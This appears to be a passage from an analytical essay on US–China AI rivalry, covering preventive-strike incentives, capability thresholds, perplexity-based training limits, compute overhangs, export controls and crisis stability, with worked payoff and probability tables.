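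Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive unevenly. It might transform some fields while making slower progress in others, such as biology or strategic decisions, where too many causes interact. He therefore expects no single moment that gives one side complete superiority. He adds that leaders on both sides so far seem to share this view. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

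In an earlier essay with two colleagues, Mazarr drew a more alarming conclusion from the same lack of a threshold. He warned that states practising MAIM would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. His two conclusions are compatible if the threat itself creates much of the danger. If neither side has threatened an attack, an unclear threshold gives leaders no particular reason to act today. Once both have threatened to attack at some undefined point, each must keep guessing whether the other thinks that point has arrived.

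He therefore wants the two governments to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, but he admits they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He also thinks they should improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and make their infrastructure resilient enough that an attack would achieve little.

He argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. This fits poorly with his other arguments because it assumes the kind of threshold he doubts. He does concede that a single profound threshold could change everything, and that leaders who merely believed in one might be tempted to act. His case also depends on gradual progress being slow. If a takeoff lasted three months, his thousand steps would come at about eleven a day, and the small size of each step would not reassure B's leaders much.

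### Why leaders may dismiss the danger

Another reason for inaction is that people tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues think this may lower the risk of war. The other two risks are losing the race and losing control of AI.

The same disbelief increases the risk of losing control, because leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy won't insist that their own companies make it safe. Rendall and colleagues call this attitude complacence, and they do not recommend it as a way to keep the peace. It also won't prevent war if leaders lose it suddenly, before they have a plan.

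Leaders might also change their minds without any technical event. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that most of the talk of such a race has come from Americans. They worry that China may feel forced to race if that talk takes hold. Speeches about winning could then convince Chinese leaders that there is a danger, even if steady progress in the technology had not.

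Rendall and colleagues also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. That doubt and the fear of war with a nuclear power would restrain even a government that took superintelligence seriously, so peace doesn't depend only on disbelief in superintelligence.

### Where a trigger could come from

Wars with gradual causes have often had sudden, unrelated triggers. Germany's fear of Russia had grown for years before 1914, but the crisis that led to war began with the murder of an Austrian archduke, which had nothing to do with Russia's arms programme. The attacks of September 2001 made an American invasion of Iraq much easier to justify at home, though Iraq had no part in them.

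For AI, Rendall and colleagues point to Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips. They think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Such a crisis could also leave a state with less to lose by attacking an AI programme. Suppose attacking A's programme would start a war in which B would lose 40, and stopping the programme is worth 25 to B. In normal times B doesn't attack. In a Taiwan crisis, B's leaders believe there is an even chance of war whatever they do. Attacking then raises B's expected loss by only 20, so it becomes worthwhile even though A's AI has not improved.

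AI may produce shocks of its own. Mazarr expects a series of alarming incidents, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, or models causing harm without being instructed to. He regards these incidents as a reason to build resilience and doesn't think any of them would give one country dominance. But such an incident could persuade B's leaders that AI is as powerful as the pessimists say, or they could mistake it for an attack by A.

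A government can also choose a line in advance, even an arbitrary one. Schelling observed that "no gas" is a far easier rule for two armies to keep than "some gas", because they don't have to agree on how much is too much. Uranium enrichment is gradual, but in 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, drew a line when he told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran stayed below that amount, partly by converting some of the material into another chemical form, and kept installing centrifuges. The line gave both sides something definite to watch, but it didn't cover every way Iran could make progress.

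B would also have to draw its line early. In the earlier example with uncertain estimates, a cautious B had to start responding after only two months, so its line would have to be close to what A could already do. A would probably cross such a line whether or not it was seeking dominance, and attacking A for that would be hard to justify.

Smooth progress in AI models can also suddenly change what they can do for an army. In the earlier example of an operation with 1,000 independent steps that must all work, suppose better AI halves each step's chance of failure every four months.

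| Month | Chance that a given step fails | Chance that all 1,000 steps work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 61% |
| 20 | 0.025% | 78% |

The failure rate falls at a constant pace, but in the year after month 4 the operation's chance of success rises from near zero to more than half. If B tested A's models on single steps, it would see their success rate rise from 99.6% to 99.95% over that year, which would probably not seem urgent. The example fits a cyber operation better than a disarming nuclear strike, because A could practise a cyber operation on copies of B's systems.

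### Perplexity as a possible line

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested its own line for a different purpose. It wants AI companies to stop at agreed levels of capability until they can show that going further is safe. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring those levels by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. Before each one, it gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

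loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

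*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. His forecast is a good reason to pause before that range, but it is less useful to a rival government, because a loss of 0.69 doesn't show whether a model can do anything of military importance.

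On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed limits of this kind in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to have safeguards in place before each step up. They call these limits "evolving". Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if companies can move a limit whenever they reach it, but too harsh if they must first meet a demanding safety standard.

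Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Loss measures a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, which can make it far more capable. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability.

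A company that had promised not to go below a certain loss could therefore stop the first stage just above that loss and use its computing power for the second, much as Iran kept to one limit and expanded elsewhere. Kaplan warns that this might be the more dangerous path.

The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Each company tests its models on its own code, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 76. The company that splits the passage into 100 tokens gets a loss per token of 0.76, while the one that splits it into 125 gets 0.61 and seems to have gone well past a limit of 0.68. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, and testing every model on the same text would remove the differences in test material, but the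 scores still wouldn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

Perplexity may still be worth publishing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes someone at METR who says perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone, since AI may speed up AI research largely by getting more out of the same chips.

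If American companies adopted such a limit and China could verify that they kept to it, Chinese leaders would have some evidence of restraint. But if one company exceeded the limit, Chinese leaders would have a recognisable event to respond to, which gradual progress doesn't provide, and proof that American promises don't hold. So a public limit is safest if companies will keep to it under pressure and outsiders can verify that they do. OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

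### Kreps on the danger of a long wait

Gradual progress that delays decisions also prolongs the time in which states might misjudge each other. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, argues that this "pre-AGI zone" is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. While states are unsure what their rivals can do and will tolerate, they assume the worst and may prefer to strike early. A faster race that others could follow would shorten this period. She also expects AGI to help leaders make fewer mistakes in a crisis by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

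Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But most of those crises came after 1949, when both states already had the bomb, so getting the bomb did not end the uncertainty. AGI might not end it either. If A gets AGI first, its simulations will help A's leaders understand B, but they won't help B's leaders learn what A intends to do.

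Kreps compares a slow path that is hard to observe with a fast, visible one, so much of her argument depends on visibility. She assumes "moderate" transparency, meaning that governments can follow their rivals' progress through published test results, information about models, and the amount of computing power in use. She acknowledges a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state may fall behind if it is open and its rival is secretive, and suggests that China might prefer secrecy.

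By late 2026, the leading American companies only partly met this assumption. OpenAI published its perplexity figures even though, as Pachocki admitted, they show competitors where it stands. Anthropic began to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world can't currently see what is going on inside AI companies.

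Outside evaluators have found the same problem. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a spy who obtained all of it might not know how fast Anthropic was moving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

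Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other AI developers. A fiercer race would make such information more valuable, so companies would probably reveal less as they sped up. The editors of Kreps's volume raise this possibility in contrasting her with Miles Brundage, who thinks speed is itself a danger. Progress that is both fast and visible may therefore be hard to achieve, and fast, hidden progress would combine short warning with deep uncertainty.

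Even with good transparency, her conclusion depends on how dangerous each year is. Suppose a fast transition takes one year and carries a 20% risk of war, while a slow one takes ten years and carries a 3% risk in each. If the yearly risks are independent, the slow path has a total risk of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, so it is more dangerous. At 2% a year the total is about 18%, and the slow path is safer. The two are equally risky at about 2.2% a year, and nobody can estimate the yearly risk of war precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

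The comparison also favours the fast path because it stops counting after one year. The table covers the same ten years for both paths and adds two variations.

| Path | Risk of war over ten years |
|---|---|
| Slow, 3% every year | 26% |
| Slow, 2% every year | 18% |
| Slow, starting at 3% and falling by a fifth each year | 13% |
| Fast, 20% in the first year and none afterwards | 20% |
| Fast, 20% in the first year and 1% a year afterwards | 27% |

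If a small risk remains after AGI arrives, the fast path loses its advantage over even the more dangerous constant-risk path. If states on a slow path learn to manage their rivalry, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to some extent after 1962, the slow path is clearly better. Kreps's case is strongest if the wait for AGI is long. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and over 30 years a risk of 1% a year adds up to 26%. Many forecasters now expect a much shorter wait, which weakens the case for hurrying.

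A longer wait also leaves more time for an outside event to trigger an attack. If the chance of a serious crisis over Taiwan is 10% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 65%. Whether such a crisis led to an attack on an AI programme would depend partly on whether the two governments had used the years before it to agree on what each could expect from the other.

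## Unused compute and new algorithms as causes of sudden shifts

AI could also improve suddenly even if its inputs grow smoothly. This can happen when a project has an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or unapplied methods that it can put to work all at once.

### Two kinds of overhang

A compute overhang is existing computing power that developers aren't yet using for their most advanced AI. It builds up when something other than a shortage of chips holds a project back, such as a missing idea, a tight budget or a legal limit. When the obstacle disappears, the project can quickly expand to use the available chips.

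An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better methods that developers know about, or could easily find, but have not applied. Perhaps nobody has combined them or tried them at full scale. Once developers apply these methods, they can get more from the same chips, so capability can jump without new data centres.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that if software is the last missing piece, plenty of cheap hardware will be available when somebody writes it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), and Nick Bostrom discussed "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014). In all three works, the hardware exists before the algorithm that can use it. The later debate about pausing AI added the opposite case, in which a developer knows what to do with the chips but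 is not allowed to use them, and people began to speak of software overhangs too. A forum post from that debate, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, treats unused software improvements as the largest overhang and the one that developers could exploit fastest.

The gains from unused compute and new algorithms multiply. A project that uses four times as many chips, with new algorithms that get three times as much out of each chip, gains about as much as it would from using twelve times as many chips with its old algorithms.

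Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the clearest recent case of a new method changing the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared. The score did not jump overnight, though an average over many benchmarks could hide jumps in particular skills.

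### A limit that lasts two years

Suppose the computing power available for AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and a law keeps A's largest project at its present scale for two years. When the law expires, the project can immediately use 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as much computing power.

| | Project's computing power without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 2.5 | 1 |
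| Just before the limit ends | 6.25 | 1 |
| Just after the limit ends | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| After three years | 15.6 | 15.6 |

The supply of chips grew smoothly throughout, but the project got two years of growth at once. If the law had also kept A from applying new methods, and those methods had doubled in efficiency each year, A would gain another factor of four. The total jump would then be equivalent to 25 times the original computing power.

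More chips don't immediately produce a better model. By the rule of thumb in the forum post, developers divide extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, so 6.25 times the compute means a model 2.5 times as large, trained on 2.5 times as much data. A has to find or generate that data, fix methods that worked only at the smaller scale, and obtain chips that other customers may be renting. If this takes four months and training takes three, the better model arrives seven months after the limit ends. That is slower than the table suggests, but the same growth would normally take two years, more than three times as long. A could also do much of the preparation before the limit ended, leaving only the training time.

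Running more copies of an existing model takes much less preparation. If A's AI systems already do research, A could run 6.25 times as many of them within days. Their total output would grow by less, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. The forum post assumes that research output rises with the square root of the number of copies, so 6.25 times as many copies would produce 2.5 times as much research.

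### What a jump does to windows

An overhang shortens warning time. Suppose A needs 6.25 times its present computing power to cross the threshold. If A must wait for new chips, B has two years to respond. If A already owns the chips, B has perhaps six months, the time A needs to prepare and train a model. B's analysts could be right about A's current model and still overestimate the time left by a year and a half.

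Nuclear analysts deal with a similar problem by estimating "breakout time", the time a state would need to turn the uranium it already has into enough material for a bomb. The equivalent for AI would be how long A needs to cross the threshold with the chips and methods it already has. But inspectors can weigh uranium, and they know how much a bomb requires. B could perhaps estimate A's chips from sales records and electricity use. An algorithmic overhang is much harder to see, since it might consist of a few unpublished results, or of published ones that nobody has combined.

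A follower can also use an overhang to overtake the leader. If B is six months behind A only because it has less computing power, A is using about 1.6 times as much as B. If B then draws on a reserve that multiplies its computing power by 6.25, and A has no reserve, B ends up 18 months ahead on this measure. A's leaders, who thought they were safely ahead, would suddenly have a reason to stop B before it finished training. If A had an equally large reserve, it could use it to restore its lead. The difference between the two reserves therefore matters more than the size of either one.

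About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A jump in AI capabilities that came only from unused chips would probably widen the American lead. A new algorithm could come from either country, but if both learned of it at the same time, the United States could apply it with about seven times as much computing power.

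### Growth and unused stock

Three estimates that Epoch AI published in autumn 2026 help show how fast a reserve of unused compute could build up, but they all measure growth rather than the amount left unused.

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI takes its sales data from chipmakers' financial documents and assumes that each company's sales are spread evenly over its reporting period. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The estimate includes all chips sold, whether or not they are in use.

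The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, has grown faster than computing power alone. A chip's raw speed is a poor guide to how well it runs agents, because memory and communication between chips also matter. Li (2026) introduced an index that accounts for both in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li combined the index with chip sales and calculated that capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power. If a developer suddenly found a much better method, it could therefore run far more copies of the resulting model than a year earlier. But most of that capacity is presumably already in use for other work.

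*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the third estimate, which tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason for the steep early drop is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, in which case the figures reflect competition as well as better technology.

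Falling prices help a follower. If the price of running models falls 13-fold a year, a government with a tenth of its rival's budget for running them could afford in about eleven months what the rival can afford today. The estimate doesn't cover the cost of training a new model, so it doesn't show how soon the follower could build one.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) comes closest to measuring the stock of unused computing power. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate for OpenAI converts the electrical capacity of its data centres, which the company disclosed, into the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The world had the equivalent of roughly 16 million in operation, assuming that chips take three months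 to install after a sale. The figures for the other companies are less certain.

This gives a rough idea of how large a jump a government could force. If 72% of those 16 million chips were in the United States and the US government gave OpenAI all of them, the company's computing power would rise about 6.8-fold, slightly more than in the example above. The country would lose a lot, because those chips also serve cloud customers, recommend videos and run other companies' models, and the government could redirect them only if it were willing to shut down much of that work.

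Few of the chips seem to be idle. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. The share of computing power that the leading companies don't use may also shrink. If the top two companies started with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled their amount each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

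A company can also move chips from serving customers to its own research, which outsiders would find hard to see. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 6.25-fold in under three months. The share of the company's computing power it started from is unknown, so this use may still be small, but its growth shows how fast a developer can redirect capacity it already has.

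### Chip controls as a cause of windows

Governments can also create windows deliberately. For years the United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. In early November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot was reportedly seeking such access in Europe, which US law did not then restrict, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Later that month a new US rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

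Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses its overseas access completely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese company, may delay a model release from November to 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026).

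A longer interval between releases adds to China's lag even if each new model is as competitive as before. Suppose a Moonshot model is five months behind the American frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, the company's best model is 11 months behind just before the next one arrives, and eight months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, it is 17 months behind just before the next one, and 11 on average. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gap with their own releases. American analysts would also get less frequent evidence of what Moonshot can do, and each release would look more like a jump.

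The wider lead gives American leaders more time, but it also gives Chinese leaders a reason to think their position is getting worse and that Washington intends this. Rented computing power is more like the oil that the United States denied Japan in 1941 than purchased chips are, because the supplier can cut it off. But a six-month delay in releasing a model is a much milder threat than a navy without fuel, and China can still make and buy some chips. On this evidence alone, the rule gives Beijing a strong reason to look for other supplies but only a weak reason to risk a war.

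Smuggling is one source of supply. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic spent roughly that much on computing in one month in the third quarter of 2026, though a company can use chips it owns for years. Even a modest hidden stock makes it harder for American officials to estimate what Chinese developers could do at short notice.

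If Chinese developers learn to get three times as much from each chip, they will have an algorithmic overhang to exploit when the controls lapse or China makes enough good chips itself. Controls that widen the lead today could therefore result in a sudden Chinese advance later. Such an advance is less likely if Chinese companies publish their methods, because American companies could apply them at once to a much larger stock of hardware. A chip shortage also leaves researchers with fewer experiments to learn from.

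Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell whether export controls have encouraged efficiency. The model came close to the leading American systems with comparatively little computing power. But Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted abilities from American models and used restricted Nvidia chips. If the allegations are true, K3's performance owes less to efficiency than it seems.

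Controls can create a window for the state that imposes them, too. If American officials expect China to replace the missing chips within five years, they may feel they must use their advantage before then. Chinese leaders who expect the same have good reason to wait.

### Whether a pause builds an overhang

A pause in AI development would slow a race, but some people think it would cause a more dangerous jump in capabilities later. Sam Altman similarly suggested in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff, because there would be less unused compute (a smaller "compute overhang").

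The forum post on pausing models capability as the sum of the logarithms of money spent, computing power per dollar and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when this sum reaches a fixed level. If a pause slows software progress, spending and hardware must contribute more before takeoff can begin. When it does begin, developers have more chips to run AI researchers on, and those researchers have more software improvements left to find.

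The simulations in the post vary investment instead of software because the two should have similar effects. Using up investment's room for growth three times as fast before takeoff raised the takeoff's peak speed by about 10%. When the model also included the extra copies of AI researchers that developers could run, the peak speed more than doubled. The larger increase therefore depends on how much those extra copies speed up research, which the author assumed and didn't test. The author calls the numbers illustrative and warns that the post may be wrong in important ways.

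A reply to the post argues that the room for more spending grows as the world makes more AI chips, whereas the post treats it as fixed. If so, developers who hold back from larger training runs leave a growing reserve, which makes a pause on scaling look worse and rapid spending today look better than they do in the post.

Defenders of a pause can answer that it never makes a project larger than it would otherwise be. In the table above, the limited project is smaller for two years and then the same size. If researchers use those two years to learn how to make AI safe, or governments use them to reach an agreement, a jump in 2030 could be less dangerous than smooth growth to the same level by then without such progress.

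Companies buy chips largely because they expect to profit from better models, so the stock of chips might also grow more slowly during a pause. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the jump after two years would be 2.25-fold instead of 6.25-fold. Governments could also lift the limit in steps. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a project that caught up over the third year would roughly double its computing power each quarter. That is very fast, but rivals would see several steps and could object before the last one.

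History offers some support for this side. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) found no case in which a technology that had been held back then caught up suddenly. AI could still be different, because a developer can rent many chips at once, while someone building a faster car or a taller building can't buy the missing progress.

Much of the disagreement is about what a pause would cover. A pause that stopped large training runs while chip factories kept working at full speed would build up the reserve of unused compute that critics fear. Limiting chip production as well would make that reserve much smaller, although algorithms would still improve. If only one state paused, its rival could overtake it.

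A joint pause with a fixed end date could itself create a window for preventive action. If the limit keeps A and B equal for two years while A's available computing power grows 6.25-fold and B's grows 2.25-fold, A can run a project 2.8 times as large as B's on the day the limit ends. B's leaders can work this out well in advance, so they know when their position will suddenly get worse, and the last months of the pause may be more dangerous than the first. A limit that rises gradually as each side shows it has safeguards in place avoids setting such a date. The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would work roughly like this, but they would restrict what models can do, not how many chips a company may own, so companies could still build up unused computing power while they waited for the next increase.

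## Crisis stability and arms race stability

A joint pause with a fixed end date might calm an AI race for two years but make the last months of the pause dangerous. Cold War strategists would have said that such a pause improves arms race stability but worsens crisis stability. Arms race stability means that neither side gains by building up faster in peacetime, and crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis.

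### Striking first

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He wondered whether such guesses could strengthen a temptation to strike first, too weak to cause an attack by itself, until one side attacked.

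The table puts A and B in a similar position. It gives A's payoffs, counting peace as 0, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −10 |
| A strikes | −4 | −8 |

If A is sure that B will wait, A waits too, because it would lose 4 by starting a war. But if B is going to strike, A would rather strike as well, so its choice depends on the probability p that it assigns to B striking. A's expected loss is 10p if it waits and 4(1 − p) + 8p if it strikes, so it should wait as long as p is below two-thirds.

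Suppose a new weapon reduces A's loss from a successful first strike to 1. A would now strike once p passed one-third. If a first strike left A better off than peace, A would strike even if it trusted B completely, and there would be no crisis stability.

Schelling's fear of fear matters most when the threshold for striking first is low. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B wants a war and, if B doesn't, a 25% chance that B will strike anyway because it expects an attack. A then puts the total risk of attack at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. With a threshold of one-third, A would strike at 40% but not at 20%.

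In his lecture notes, Van Evera calls reciprocal fear the common way to describe the problem but the least realistic. He thinks it almost never happens, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as threats and so don't expect others to be afraid of them. He says simple preemption does happen, citing Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. If he is right, American leaders who see their AI companies as ordinary businesses are unlikely to attack China out of fear that China fears them, but they may also fail to notice that they are frightening Beijing.

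Van Evera is just as sceptical about first-move advantages in general. For one to be real, the attacker must be able to achieve surprise, the surprise must shift the balance of forces, and attacking must be easy enough for the attacker to build on that shift. He thinks real first-move advantages are very rare, though states often imagine them. Even an imagined advantage does harm, because a state that hopes to surprise its rival has to hide its strength and grievances. China did this before it entered the Korean War in 1950, so the United States did not know what it was provoking.

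### Building faster

An arms race can be unstable even if no state is considering an attack. Suppose each state can keep its AI programme at its present pace or speed it up. Speeding up lowers a state's payoff by 2, getting ahead raises it by 5, and falling behind lowers it by 5. These are again A's payoffs.

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −5 |
| A speeds up | 3 | −2 |

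A does better by speeding up whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both therefore speed up, which takes 2 off each side's payoff and puts neither ahead. They would both hold back only if speeding up took more than 5 off a side's payoff.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play or the chance of a preemptive strike. The result for repeated play is surprising, since rivals who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that don't do what their makers intend.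 In the table, this is like lowering the payoff from speeding up.

Arms races and wars often occur together, but Van Evera warns that hostility between states may cause both. He still thinks racing can contribute to war by opening windows, since one side usually builds faster than the other for a while. Racing can also convince each side that the other means harm.

### When a measure helps one and harms the other

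In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both sides kept adding warheads. To see why this mattered, suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles A fires | Missiles B loses | A has left | B has left |
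|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

With one warhead per missile, A disarms itself by attacking. With ten, A destroys all of B's missiles and keeps most of its own. Both rows comply with the freeze. A limit meant to slow the arms race therefore left each side free to make a first strike more attractive. (The real balance was much safer than the table, because both countries also had missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not reliably find.)

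Mobile missiles can make a crisis more stable but an arms race less stable. An attacker can't easily hit a missile that moves on a truck, so its owner has less reason to fire early in a crisis. But a rival can't easily count these missiles either, so it may build more of its own to be safe. In 1985 the United States proposed banning mobile land-based missiles, partly because it doubted it could verify a limit on them.

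### Few, vital and exposed

An AI race can be intense without giving either side a reason to strike first. American and Chinese companies can spend enormous sums trying to outdo each other while both governments know that an attack on a few data centres would achieve little and might start a war. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to follow the United States closely and overtake it in applying the technology. Destroying the leader's research would hurt a follower that learns from it.

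An arms race that has slowed could also be dangerous. Suppose A and B have agreed to slow down, but each runs its best AI in four huge data centres and relies on it to defend its computer networks. If a surprise attack can disable three sites, the victim keeps a quarter of its capacity while the attacker keeps all of its own. The victim may be unable to retaliate because it has lost the AI that would have planned its response. If each side had 40 smaller sites instead, the same attack would leave the victim with more than 90% of its capacity.

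A first strike is worthwhile only if the AI sites are few, vital and exposed. If the armed forces could manage without the AI for some months, losing three of four sites would be expensive but would not leave the country defenceless.

A faster takeoff increases the damage such a strike can do. A rival set back three months loses three months of work at today's pace, but 30 months' worth if progress is ten times faster. The attacker gains more and the victim loses more, so both have a stronger reason to strike first. In a very fast takeoff, only a government that already had the means of sabotage would feel this pressure. Preparing those means in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would make threats more believable but also let either side strike at short notice.

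The pressure to strike first is strongest when the lead is narrow. If A is two months ahead, a three-month setback for A puts B in front, while the same setback for B extends A's lead to five months, so each side's position depends heavily on who strikes first. If A is 24 months ahead, B ends up 21 months behind if it attacks and 27 months behind if A does. A stays far ahead either way, so who strikes first matters much less. B may still have a preventive motive when the lead is wide, as the earlier comparison of leads found, but it would gain little by striking before A does.

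Takeoff speed and the size of the lead also affect how much A gains by building faster. Suppose A could gain an extra month of lead by spending an amount it values as much as four months of progress at today's pace. At today's pace, the extra month isn't worth the money. At ten times that pace, it is worth ten months of today's progress, so A has reason to spend the money. An extra month is worth most when it could change the outcome. In the earlier example, A was six months ahead and needed eight months to turn superintelligence into a lasting advantage, so two more months would have been decisive. They would matter far less if A were already two years ahead.

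### Brundage on speed

In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that fast, fierce competition makes international crises likely. He expects companies and governments to cut corners on safety because being first brings advantages, and he sees signs of this already. According to Brundage, companies sometimes held back finished models for many months around 2023, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if rivals did.

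Brundage describes several kinds of crisis, and two involve armed forces directly. One is a "flash war", which he compares to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before people understand what is happening. The other is a war to stop a rival from getting an AI capability that looks intolerable, such as one that could cancel a nuclear deterrent. (He calls it preemptive, but the motive is preventive.)

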